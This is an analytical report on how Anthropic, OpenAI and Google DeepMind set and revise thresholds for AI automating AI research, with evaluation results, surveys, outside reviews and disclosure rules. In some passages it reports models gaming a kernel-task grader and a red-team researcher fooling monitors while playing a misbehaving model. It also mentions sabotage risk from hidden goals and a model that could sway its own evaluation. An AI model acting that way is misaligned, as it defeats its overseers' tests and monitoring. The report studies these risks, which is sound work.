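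Anthropic reduced its obligation by rewriting the policy as RSP 3.0, because of general conditions in the industry and in politics. It did not invoke its footnote when it announced the new version, so it did not have to identify a competitor that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Careful conditions on an exception give limited protection if a company can replace the whole policy more easily than it can meet them.

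Both companies now propose rules that would also bind their competitors. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. This is close to what Anthropic promised on its own in 2023. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set limit. They argued that careful companies would then no longer be at a disadvantage.

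Companies would need a shared measure to apply a common rule, and one is hard to find. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reported. Those improvements could account for much of a model's research ability, so a company might automate much of its research while its perplexity score barely changed. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

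## How developers judged their models against the thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Each time Anthropic judged its models against its research thresholds between 2025 and August 2026, it placed them below. It became less confident in this judgment as the models improved, because they passed most of the tests it had designed to rule the thresholds out. From late 2025 it also published sabotage risk reports, which assess the danger that a model with goals of its own will secretly undermine the people or systems around it. The AI R&D-4 threshold would have required such an assessment, but Anthropic never declared that a model had reached it.

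| Model and date | Policy | Main evidence | Result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Automated research tasks | Below AI R&D-4 | METR reviewed a pilot sabotage report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Survey of 18 staff; automated tasks near their limit | Below AI R&D-4 | Outside experts commented on the results |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | RSP 2.2 | Survey of 16 staff | Below AI R&D-4, in a "gray zone" | METR reviewed the argument after release |
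| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | RSP 3 | Judgments about replacing staff and about the cause of recent gains | Below, with less confidence | METR's review did not cover it |
| All models as of 15 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Estimate that research was less than twice as fast | Below, with less confidence | Long-Term Benefit Trust requested none |

### Claude Opus 4 and a practice safety case

Anthropic's early assessments relied on automated tasks that were easier than a junior researcher's whole job. A model that failed the tasks could not do the job, so failure was good evidence that the model was below AI R&D-4, but passing was much weaker evidence that it had reached that threshold.

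Opus 4 was below the threshold, so Anthropic (2025) said that compliance with its policy did not depend on its pilot sabotage risk report on the model. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the report as practice for later obligations. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR each reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews.

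The evidence in the report ended at 20 August 2025, and Anthropic finalized the report 67 days later, on 26 October. If research ran at five times its usual pace, those 67 days would bring about eleven months of ordinary progress (author's arithmetic). A company relying on such a case would have to write it much faster.

### Claude Opus 4.5 reaches the limit of the tests

Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released with the model in November, that the model had roughly reached the maximum scores the company had set for a straightforward rule-out. The table gives the model's results beside those of Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later.

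| Test | Level set by Anthropic | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, a small program that does a model's basic calculations | 100x on average | Best 252x | Best 190x, or 427x with an experimental scaffold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4x | 16.5x | 34x |
| Building tools that help a weaker model play a text-based game-like task | 0.9 | Best 0.975 | Best 0.975 |
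| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | Best 19.5 | Best 22.0 |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version (a lower error is better) | 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language, complex tests | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| A suite of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Hard software problems, used for the checkpoint | More than 22.5 of 45 | 21 | 21.2 |

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work. In the kernel tests, the experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's best speedup. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300x speedup. Opus 4.6 failed the complex compiler tests, which also represent about 40 hours of work, so the benchmark results were inconsistent on whether it could do week-long tasks.

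Some of the scores also need careful interpretation. Anthropic often reported a model's best result from many attempts, which is cautious when the aim is to rule out an ability but can make the model look more reliable than it is. Anthropic also dropped two other versions of the kernel task because recent models often broke the instructions and the automatic grader accepted the result, so high scores on those versions reflected cheating as well as skill.

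Both models scored just under the pass mark on the checkpoint problems, but Anthropic did not rule out the research thresholds on that basis. That was sensible, because missing the mark by one or two problems out of 45 is weak evidence about the abilities of a model that has passed harder research tests.

#### The survey of heavy users

For the remaining evidence, Anthropic asked 18 technical employees, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of its coding tool Claude Code, to spend over two hours testing Opus 4.5 on their own research work. It decided in advance to rule out that Opus 4.5 had reached the threshold if fewer than half thought the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3x.

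None of the 18 thought the model had crossed AI R&D-4, though two, with serious caveats, called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. The median participant reported a 100% improvement in productivity, or 2x, so the model passed under the rule. The mean was 220%, or 3.2x, so a rule based on the mean would have given the opposite result on productivity (author's arithmetic). The median was the better choice because a few very high estimates can raise the mean a lot in a group of 18, but the model did not pass by a large margin.

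Most participants would rather have lost access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code. Anthropic took this as a sign that the gain came from the model and the tool together, with the tool contributing more. A judgment about a model can therefore become outdated if someone builds a better tool around it, even if the model stays the same.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 would lack the coherence, communication and situational judgment that a junior researcher needs over several weeks. It also thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding were not very far from the threshold.

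Anthropic had not written a full safety case about misalignment for Opus 4.5. It relied on a preliminary audit, which found less misaligned behaviour than in any other recent frontier model, and on its belief that it could argue at least as strongly for Opus 4.5 as it had for Opus 4. If Anthropic was wrong to judge that Opus 4.5 had not reached AI R&D-4, it lacked the affirmative case required at that threshold. To address this in later models, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report, to the standard required at AI R&D-4, for every frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

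### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), meaning that their scores no longer distinguished more capable models from less capable ones. Anthropic wrote that it would probably stop using these tests. It based its judgment of the model mainly on a new survey.

This time Anthropic chose 16 technical employees from a wider range of jobs, including infrastructure and maintenance. Heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, so a survey of them alone could overstate what a model can do for everyone else. But people who use a model less also know less about its abilities, and Anthropic acknowledged this tradeoff.

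Anthropic asked 16 participants whether Opus 4.6, given three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools, would be more likely than not to serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven initially thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five, some of whom had also given answers that seemed to conflict with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the company, each of the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

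The follow-up may have corrected real misunderstandings, but it could move the result in only one direction because Anthropic did not question the eleven respondents whose answers favoured its conclusion. One of them might have misread the threshold as harder to meet than it was. Unlike in the previous survey, Anthropic also had not set a rule-out level beforehand, although it expected a model at AI R&D-4 to receive many positive answers across most fields of work.

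Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a substantial minority view. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9^16 ≈ 0.185, author's arithmetic).

Participants reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes completed a week's entry-level work in less than a day with some guidance, but that it lacked "taste", struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Internal data on Claude Code also included many real tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

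Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold but in a "gray zone" where it was unclear how far below. The company thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could have used this work to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic thought the risk was not significant, partly because it had found no sign of coherent dangerous goals in the model. This is a small example of the problem the research thresholds exist to address, because a model was already helping to assess whether models were safe.

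### Why Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed

RSP 2.2 required Anthropic to show that its model was unlikely to have crossed AI R&D-4, which would be difficult for a company that describes the margin as unclear. Anthropic got around this by applying both safeguards that the policy required for models past the threshold. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, and the company published a sabotage risk report on 10 February, a few days after the release. These measures met the policy's requirements if the report was good enough.

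This is a reasonable way to handle an ambiguous threshold. Employees may be tempted to give convenient answers if they know their answers could trigger burdensome obligations, and the temptation is weaker if the company will adopt the safeguards regardless. Anthropic also said that it would no longer have to make difficult calls about edge cases to comply with its policy.

The public learns less when a company adopts the safeguards for a threshold but denies that its model has crossed it. Anthropic had once hoped that governments and other companies would react to a crossing, but a denial leaves them with nothing to react to. The approach also works only while the company is able to put the next set of safeguards in place. At AI R&D-5, Anthropic would have needed security against states, which it could not have applied as a precaution to avoid an argument about the evidence.

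*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, collected mixed reactions to the survey of Anthropic employees. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect the model to be dangerous but found the evidence flimsy. He objected that Anthropic was assessing its own model and that groupthink or professional pressure could affect employees' answers. Others gave Anthropic credit for publishing enough detail to make such criticism possible.

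### METR's review

METR examined the argument more closely after Anthropic repeated it in its first Risk Report under RSP 3.0. In that report, which covered all its models, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, mainly because Opus 4.6 could not replace entry-level staff. METR (2026) published two versions of its review on 8 May, one of the report as it then stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

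METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds the report's evidence for this inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research.

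That second kind of evidence is only available after a model's release. METR's agreement therefore supports the verdict in hindsight, but a company cannot wait for such evidence when deciding whether to release a model or use it widely for research.

METR mainly objected that the survey's crucial question was too coarse. Participants who saw almost no chance of replacement and those who saw a 45% chance would both choose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if every participant chose it, the probability that the threshold was near could still be high. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting participants enter any percentage.

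METR also found signs that the survey might have led people towards low answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, participants read in the introduction that their answers would help to rule it in or out, and the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR added that its own trials with software developers had made it doubt whether people can accurately judge how much AI helps them.

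One correction METR expected from Anthropic concerned the headline result that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate because one of the five employees whom Anthropic had contacted again never directly answered the question. The other fifteen participants had put the chance of the model meeting the threshold below 50%.

METR's deeper objection to the threshold was that ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger Anthropic described, which was research moving too quickly for its safeguards. Models might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Progress could then become much faster even though no one had been fully replaced. Anthropic's old policy had a separate threshold for acceleration, AI R&D-5, but the company's tests for it were still preliminary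 when it judged Opus 4.6.

METR had access to nonpublic material, such as the survey questions and internal data on the pace of improvement. Its independence was limited, however, because Anthropic could veto publication of the review while the two organizations were piloting the process. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not a veto.

METR also tested monitoring, one of the safeguards a sabotage risk report depends on. In its June progress report, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for weeks, playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. Monitoring therefore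 seems to depend heavily on access to a model's reasoning before it acts.

### Mythos Preview and the August 2026 Risk Report

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, exceeded the best human performance on all of the automated research tasks, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's evaluations. On the kernel task it reached 399x, compared with 190x for Opus 4.6 on the standard scaffold. However, Opus 4.6 had reached 427x with the experimental scaffold, which again makes it hard to separate a model's ability from that of its tools.

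Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below the research threshold, but with less confidence than for any previous model. The model could not yet substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Capabilities were improving faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the extra gains to advances by human researchers.

The second reason is harder to check. A doubling of the rate of progress can have several causes, and by 2026 Anthropic's researchers were using models for much of their work. If a researcher has an idea and a model runs a hundred experiments that show how to make it work, it is unclear how much each contributed to the advance. To separate their contributions, the company would need to estimate how long the same researchers would have taken without AI.

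For several later models, Anthropic relied on comparisons with models it had already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, of 28 May, concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, of 24 July, made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. This approach saves work and is sound if the comparison is accurate, but an error in assessing the leading model carries over to every model measured against it.

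The August Risk Report judged all of the models together as of 15 July, a week after Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research. Webull reported that Anthropic rated the overall risk from automated research as low and found that none of its models met the threshold. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, and research was significantly faster as a result, though Anthropic did not believe AI had doubled its speed.

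The report also covered Model 2, an unreleased system. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 publicly, which does not rule out using it for internal research.

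A revised threshold can change a verdict even if the models stay the same, and the verdicts alone don't show that the threshold changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example from the threshold for novel weapons. A model once met this threshold if it could significantly help people seeking such weapons, but under the new wording it must "functionally substitute" for experts who are hard to find. Anthropic reported that its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

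No outside body had reviewed the August report at the request of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had gained the power in April to request such a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thought the trust should at least request one next time. He also said that a month between the coverage date and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. The verdict was soon out of date. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 introduced a more capable model that advanced the frontier in coding and scientific reasoning, and that the July assessment could not have covered.

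### OpenAI's findings and its automated intern

In August 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it reached the same judgment about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The first model it designated Critical in any category was Astra, for cybersecurity.

Outside evaluators were less involved in findings about self-improvement than in findings about other areas. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. METR did evaluate a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its deployment.

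On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The High threshold sounds similar but depends on how much difference a model makes to the whole research staff, rather than on what it can do when given a task. A model reaches High if it has the impact of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

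An intern is less experienced than a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI can run many copies of its AI intern at once. If each researcher could give ten copies a few days' work and get usable results by evening, the copies might help more than a single experienced assistant. They would help less if they needed constant help themselves, and people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

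The claim therefore does not establish that OpenAI had a High model, but it makes the question pressing. OpenAI presented the system as a real milestone in automating research, and its framework requires security controls at High, along with significant progress on the safeguards for Critical. To answer the question, OpenAI would need to publish an estimate of the system's effect on its researchers compared with 2024, because the length of task the system can finish is only part of that effect.

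### Google DeepMind's findings

Google DeepMind found that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Gemini 3 Pro had reached any of its critical capability levels for AI research. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro under FSF 2.0, when a model could reach the lower level through ability alone. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 under FSF 3.0, which counts only acceleration that has already happened, so a finding made on the day of release is weak evidence about the lower level.

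The later finding becomes informative only if Google DeepMind repeats it after its researchers have used the model for some months. A finding at release is more informative about the higher level, because that level still depends on the model's ability.

### Four frameworks applied to one company's figures

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. It also reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and people still supervised the work. According to Anthropic, research was still less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI. The analysis below treats all three figures as accurate and applies each framework to a company in this position.

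| Framework | Threshold | Figure that bears on it most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.2 | AI R&D-4, a junior researcher's whole job | 26% led by Claude | Undecided, so the safeguards apply |
| RSP 2.2 | AI R&D-5, dramatic acceleration | Less than 2x | Not reached, unless a projection shows otherwise |
| RSP 3.4 | Revised threshold for automated research | Less than 2x | Not met, according to Anthropic |
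| Preparedness Framework 2 | High | All three | Plausibly reached |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | Critical | Less than 2x | Lagging indicator not reached |
| FSF 3.1 | Acceleration | Less than 2x | Undecided, because "substantially" has no number |
| FSF 3.1 | Automation | 26% led by Claude | Not reached if every team counts; undecided if one is enough |

The share of code written by Claude is the least useful figure, because writing code is only one part of research, and a person may still have decided what the code should do, checked it and interpreted the results. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and Claude does 80% of it without taking up any human time, the researcher would save 32% of the working week and become 1 / 0.68, or about 1.5 times, as productive (author's arithmetic, with an illustrative share for coding). The 80% figure would mean less if checking the code took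 longer than writing it used to.

By the same reasoning, if Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74, author's arithmetic). Help with the other 74% would raise this figure, and supervision would lower it. The estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement that research is significantly faster but has not doubled in speed.

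Under RSP 2.2, neither figure could show that Claude had fully automated an entry-level researcher's job. Claude might lead a quarter of the work in every project without doing any job from start to finish, or it might have taken over nearly all the work junior staff used to do. But Anthropic would have had to demonstrate that its models were below the threshold, and these figures would have made that harder. It would probably have done what it did for Opus 4.6, which was to apply ASL-3 security and write a case about misalignment.

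The lack of a doubling in research productivity is better evidence about AI R&D-5. Even if productivity had doubled while computation grew at its usual rate, overall progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast as normal, according to the earlier calculation for RSP 3.1. With less than a doubling, it would be slower than that. However, Anthropic had defined the threshold so that projected acceleration was enough to meet it. The share of work led by AI rose by 25 percentage points in six months, and would reach about half by February 2027 if it kept rising at that rate (author's arithmetic). AI could lead half of the work without doubling its speed, but a company applying the old rule would have had to say what it expected.

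In Anthropic's surveys, the median participant reported a doubling of productivity with Opus 4.5 and again with Opus 4.6. Yet in August, with stronger models in use, the company did not think that research as a whole had doubled in speed. The self-reports may be unreliable, a concern METR has raised. Delays that AI assistants can't remove, such as waiting for experiments to finish running, could also explain the difference.

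These figures come closer to meeting OpenAI's High threshold than any other. An assistant who did a third of each researcher's work would make the researcher about 1.5 times as productive (author's arithmetic), so High requires much less than a doubling. High's 2024 baseline also suits Anthropic's comparison, because Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025. If OpenAI had published the same figures about itself, it would have had good reason to treat its model as High and little basis for calling it Critical. The figures are far from showing a fivefold acceleration, and Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview could not replace senior scientists counts against calling the model a "superhuman" researcher.

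Whether a model has reached Google DeepMind's acceleration level depends on whether its use caused AI progress to speed up, and on how large an acceleration counts as substantial. People have used Claude for AI development, and Anthropic found that capabilities were rising faster than the earlier trend, but it attributed the extra gains to its human researchers. Another company with the same evidence could attribute more of the gains to the model, and would then owe a safety case before any further high-risk internal use.

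The same company would therefore have different duties depending on the framework. Better measurements could narrow the disagreement, and METR recommended two that do not rely on employees' impressions: how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much a developer spends on research inputs. If efficiency began to rise much faster while spending on staff and experiments grew at its old rate, it would be hard to attribute the acceleration to anything but the models.

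## Who may change the obligations and what they must disclose

A company whose model reaches a research threshold can apply the safeguards its framework requires, or it can change the threshold. None of the three frameworks requires anyone outside the company to approve such a change. The frameworks differ in who inside the company must approve it and in how much the company promises to tell the public.

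### How each company amends its framework

| | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, FSF 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who is consulted or reviews it | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| Who decides | Board of directors | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | Not specified |
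| Regular review | All thresholds, whenever safeguards go up | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Publication | Before the change takes effect | No rule | No rule |
| Record of changes | A changelog of "any differences" | No rule, but version 2 lists "key changes" | No rule, but version 3.1 lists its own changes |

Anthropic made the firmest commitments, but it could change them without the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it only had to consult. Under RSP 3.2, the trust also approves the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports and receives regular briefings, according to Anthropic's page of updates. These new powers concern reports about models, not the wording of the policy.

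If a passage was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer on what it meant, and aim to clarify the text in the next update.

RSP 3.0 also lets Anthropic change its obligations on automated research without amending the policy itself. According to GovAI, Anthropic now commits, at the threshold for automated research, to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. If it rewrites one of those goals, it changes what the threshold requires. After meeting a Roadmap goal, Anthropic replaced it with more detailed ones and announced the changes in April 2026.

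At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. Leadership can also decide without the group, and it appoints the group's members and chair. The main check is therefore the board, whose Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. A blog post critical of the company, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, doubted that either body would successfully oppose the leadership.

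OpenAI's first yearly review of version 2 of its framework was due in April 2026. The company promised to "review and potentially update" it, so OpenAI could meet this commitment without changing the text.

Google DeepMind promises an earlier review if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or the company is not following it. Each review must cover both adequacy and compliance, which is useful because a company can neglect a well-written policy. But Google DeepMind does not promise to publish the result, and it does not name the governance bodies, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are independent of the people building the models.

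### What the changelogs leave out

The table takes eight changes described in earlier sections and shows whether the developer's own list of changes mentions them.

| Change | Listed? | Reason given in the list? |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0: replication becomes a checkpoint | Yes | Yes |
| RSP 2.1: no promise to define the next level's evaluations | In the policy's changelog, but not in the web summary | Yes |
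| RSP 2.2: fewer insiders within ASL-3 security | Yes | Yes |
| By RSP 2.2: no reference to "representative tasks" at the entry-level threshold | No | No |
| Preparedness Framework 2: no test after every 2x rise in effective compute | No | No |
| Preparedness Framework 2: outside audits only if OpenAI sees a need | No | No |
| Preparedness Framework 2: a higher Critical threshold for research | No | No |
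| FSF 3.1: approval for "high-risk" instead of "large-scale" internal use | No | No |

Anthropic's changelog is the most complete and the only one that regularly gives reasons, but it falls short of the company's promise to record "any differences". Anthropic partly makes up for this with redlines, which are marked-up copies that show every change of wording. By November 2026 its website listed redlines for RSP 2.2 and for every version from 3.1 to 3.4, but not for RSP 2.1, which split the research threshold, or RSP 3.0. A redline for RSP 3.0 would have been little help because that version was a complete rewrite, but one for RSP 2.1 would have shown the withdrawn promise immediately.

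OpenAI lists twelve changes and says these are only the key ones. It states some of them openly, such as giving less priority to safety drills. But it presents the exception for competitors' conduct with the words "clarify our focus on marginal risk", although the exception gave OpenAI a new permission.

Google DeepMind lists changes only for version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. For earlier versions it gives a date and a link, so readers have to compare the documents to find out, for example, that version 3.0 dropped the sentence about putting development on hold.

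A redline marks every change to the text, whether or not the developer thinks it matters. But it doesn't show how important each change is, so a reader could easily miss an amended footnote about insiders. Readers need both the redline and an explanation of the changes.

### Anthropic's changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. About seven weeks before the release, it had withdrawn its promise to define the next level in advance, and eight days before the release, it had narrowed the ASL-3 protection against insiders. Critics objected to both changes.

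Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released the model without meeting requirements it had once promised to meet. In 2023, the company had committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed the definition of an ASL.

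The texts do not fully support either side. Anthropic recorded its decision "not to maintain" the promise in the changelog entry for March 2025, which implies that the promise had survived in some form until then. The October revision therefore cannot be the whole answer. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before releasing the model, so it did not break the policy in force. By then it had also written higher thresholds, though not the safeguards for them.

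The complaint about disclosure is stronger. In its web summary of RSP 2.1, Anthropic announced a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds but did not mention the promise it had dropped. Obsolete later added to its article that Anthropic had discussed the change in a redline linked from the same website. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but someone who read only the summary would not have known that the new commitment replaced an earlier one.

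The summary of the insider change was accurate, and the changelog gave reasons for it. Critics objected mainly to the timing and to Anthropic's calling the revision minor. RSP 2.2 required the company to publish a change before it took effect but set no notice period, so Anthropic could follow its own procedure and still lower a standard just over a week before having to meet it.

The timing does not show why Anthropic changed the standard. A company preparing to apply a standard may find that the standard covers more people than intended, or that it cannot comply, and it would be just as likely to make the change then in either case. Anthropic's stated reasons concern the threats and not its own readiness, so they do not settle the question either. A rule that looser standards apply only to models whose training begins after publication would remove most of the suspicion that a company loosened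 a standard because it could not comply.

### OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models

The day after OpenAI published version 2, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected to the removal of the requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was happy overall that it had updated the framework and said the update was not strictly required.

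Fine-tuning matters in these tests because a model may do a dangerous task badly until someone trains it further on that task. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's promise in the Beta to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as base models. In version 2, OpenAI says its tests should use a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds and the best available scaffolds. It mentions fine-tuning as an example of what it should do "if the weights will be released".

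Adler was therefore right that the general promise had been removed, but Version 2 still covers some fine-tuned models. OpenAI must reassess a model if the company starts letting customers fine-tune it and its earlier reports no longer apply, or if the company has reason to believe that fine-tuning has greatly increased the model's capabilities.

Goldman and Kahn's article contains no reply from OpenAI on this point. The closest thing to a reply is version 2's reasoning that a test should match what attackers could do with the access they are likely to have. If customers can only send a model questions, testing a fine-tuned version may exaggerate the danger.

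This reasoning works less well for AI research. OpenAI's own researchers can fine-tune a model, and so can anyone who steals the weights. A test without fine-tuning could therefore underestimate how much the model would speed up research. The error should shrink once researchers are using the model, because OpenAI defines the High threshold by the model's effect on their work. But by then the company may already need the safeguards.

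The change log does not mention that OpenAI dropped its promise to test fine-tuned versions. It lists "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's capabilities, which sounds like an addition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the company had ignored both that promise and the Beta's promise of independent audits, and calls the new wording on audits "weaker but more honest". If the post is right, the revision brought the text closer to what OpenAI was doing, and OpenAI could not have published a complete change log without admitting that it had broken its promises.

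### What employees and the public can see

Outsiders can compare two versions of a framework, but they can seldom check whether a company followed either one. Employees are in a better position to check. At OpenAI, they may request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic's staff could report suspected breaches anonymously. The company also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's procedures.

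RSP 3.4 lets Anthropic share the unredacted Risk Report with fewer employees. Anthropic previously had to share it with all staff who had regular clearance, and now has to share it with at least 200 employees. The same version requires the public report to show where Anthropic has removed material.

Public disclosure also depends on which models a company counts as frontier models. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and had justified this by saying that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told them that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

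### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, after all the revisions of 2023 to 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this law and the EU's code of practice. In it, OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its justification for them within 30 days of an update. It also promises to present these changes to its board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

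The law requires a developer to explain changes to its framework but does not prevent it from making them. Suppose a developer raises its research threshold a month before its next model would have reached the old one. The developer must publish the new threshold and a reason, but nobody outside the company has to accept the reason. If the developer had ignored the old threshold instead, it would have failed to comply with its own framework. A company that expects to fall short therefore has an incentive to amend the framework first.

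Explanations are still useful, because critics can test specific ones, such as Anthropic's reasons for the insider exclusion. They could do much less with the brief reason Anthropic gave for the new research threshold in RSP 3.4. The usefulness of requiring a justification therefore depends largely on how detailed it must be and which changes count as material. A developer that considered a change like the insider exclusion minor, as Anthropic did, might conclude that the California law didn't require it to justify the change.

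The 30-day deadline is also less strict than Anthropic's voluntary rule in RSP 2.2, because it lets a developer publish after the change has taken effect.

#### Which document the law covers

OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's separate compliance framework for the same law. The rule on published justifications may therefore not directly apply to the documents that contain the thresholds that have attracted most of the attention.

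OpenAI's legal framework places self-improvement under "loss of control", which has three tiers. At the second, a model has roughly the impact of an expert carrying out complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and may escape human control without the monitors noticing. The Preparedness Framework contains a 2024 baseline, a fivefold acceleration threshold and a duty to halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards. The legal framework's tiers include none of these, so OpenAI could delete them from the Preparedness Framework without changing the legal framework.

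OpenAI does write that the two documents "together describe" its practices, so a regulator might not accept such a clean division. The legal framework also covers less internal use. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. A model that greatly sped up OpenAI's research without circumventing oversight could fall outside the framework until release.

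#### The EU code and New York's law

Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. OpenAI says the code requires it to assess at least once every 12 months whether its framework is adequate. If it finds that it has not followed the code, it must draw up a plan to correct this. OpenAI must also update its report on a model if its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, and it considers every six months whether its most capable models need an update.

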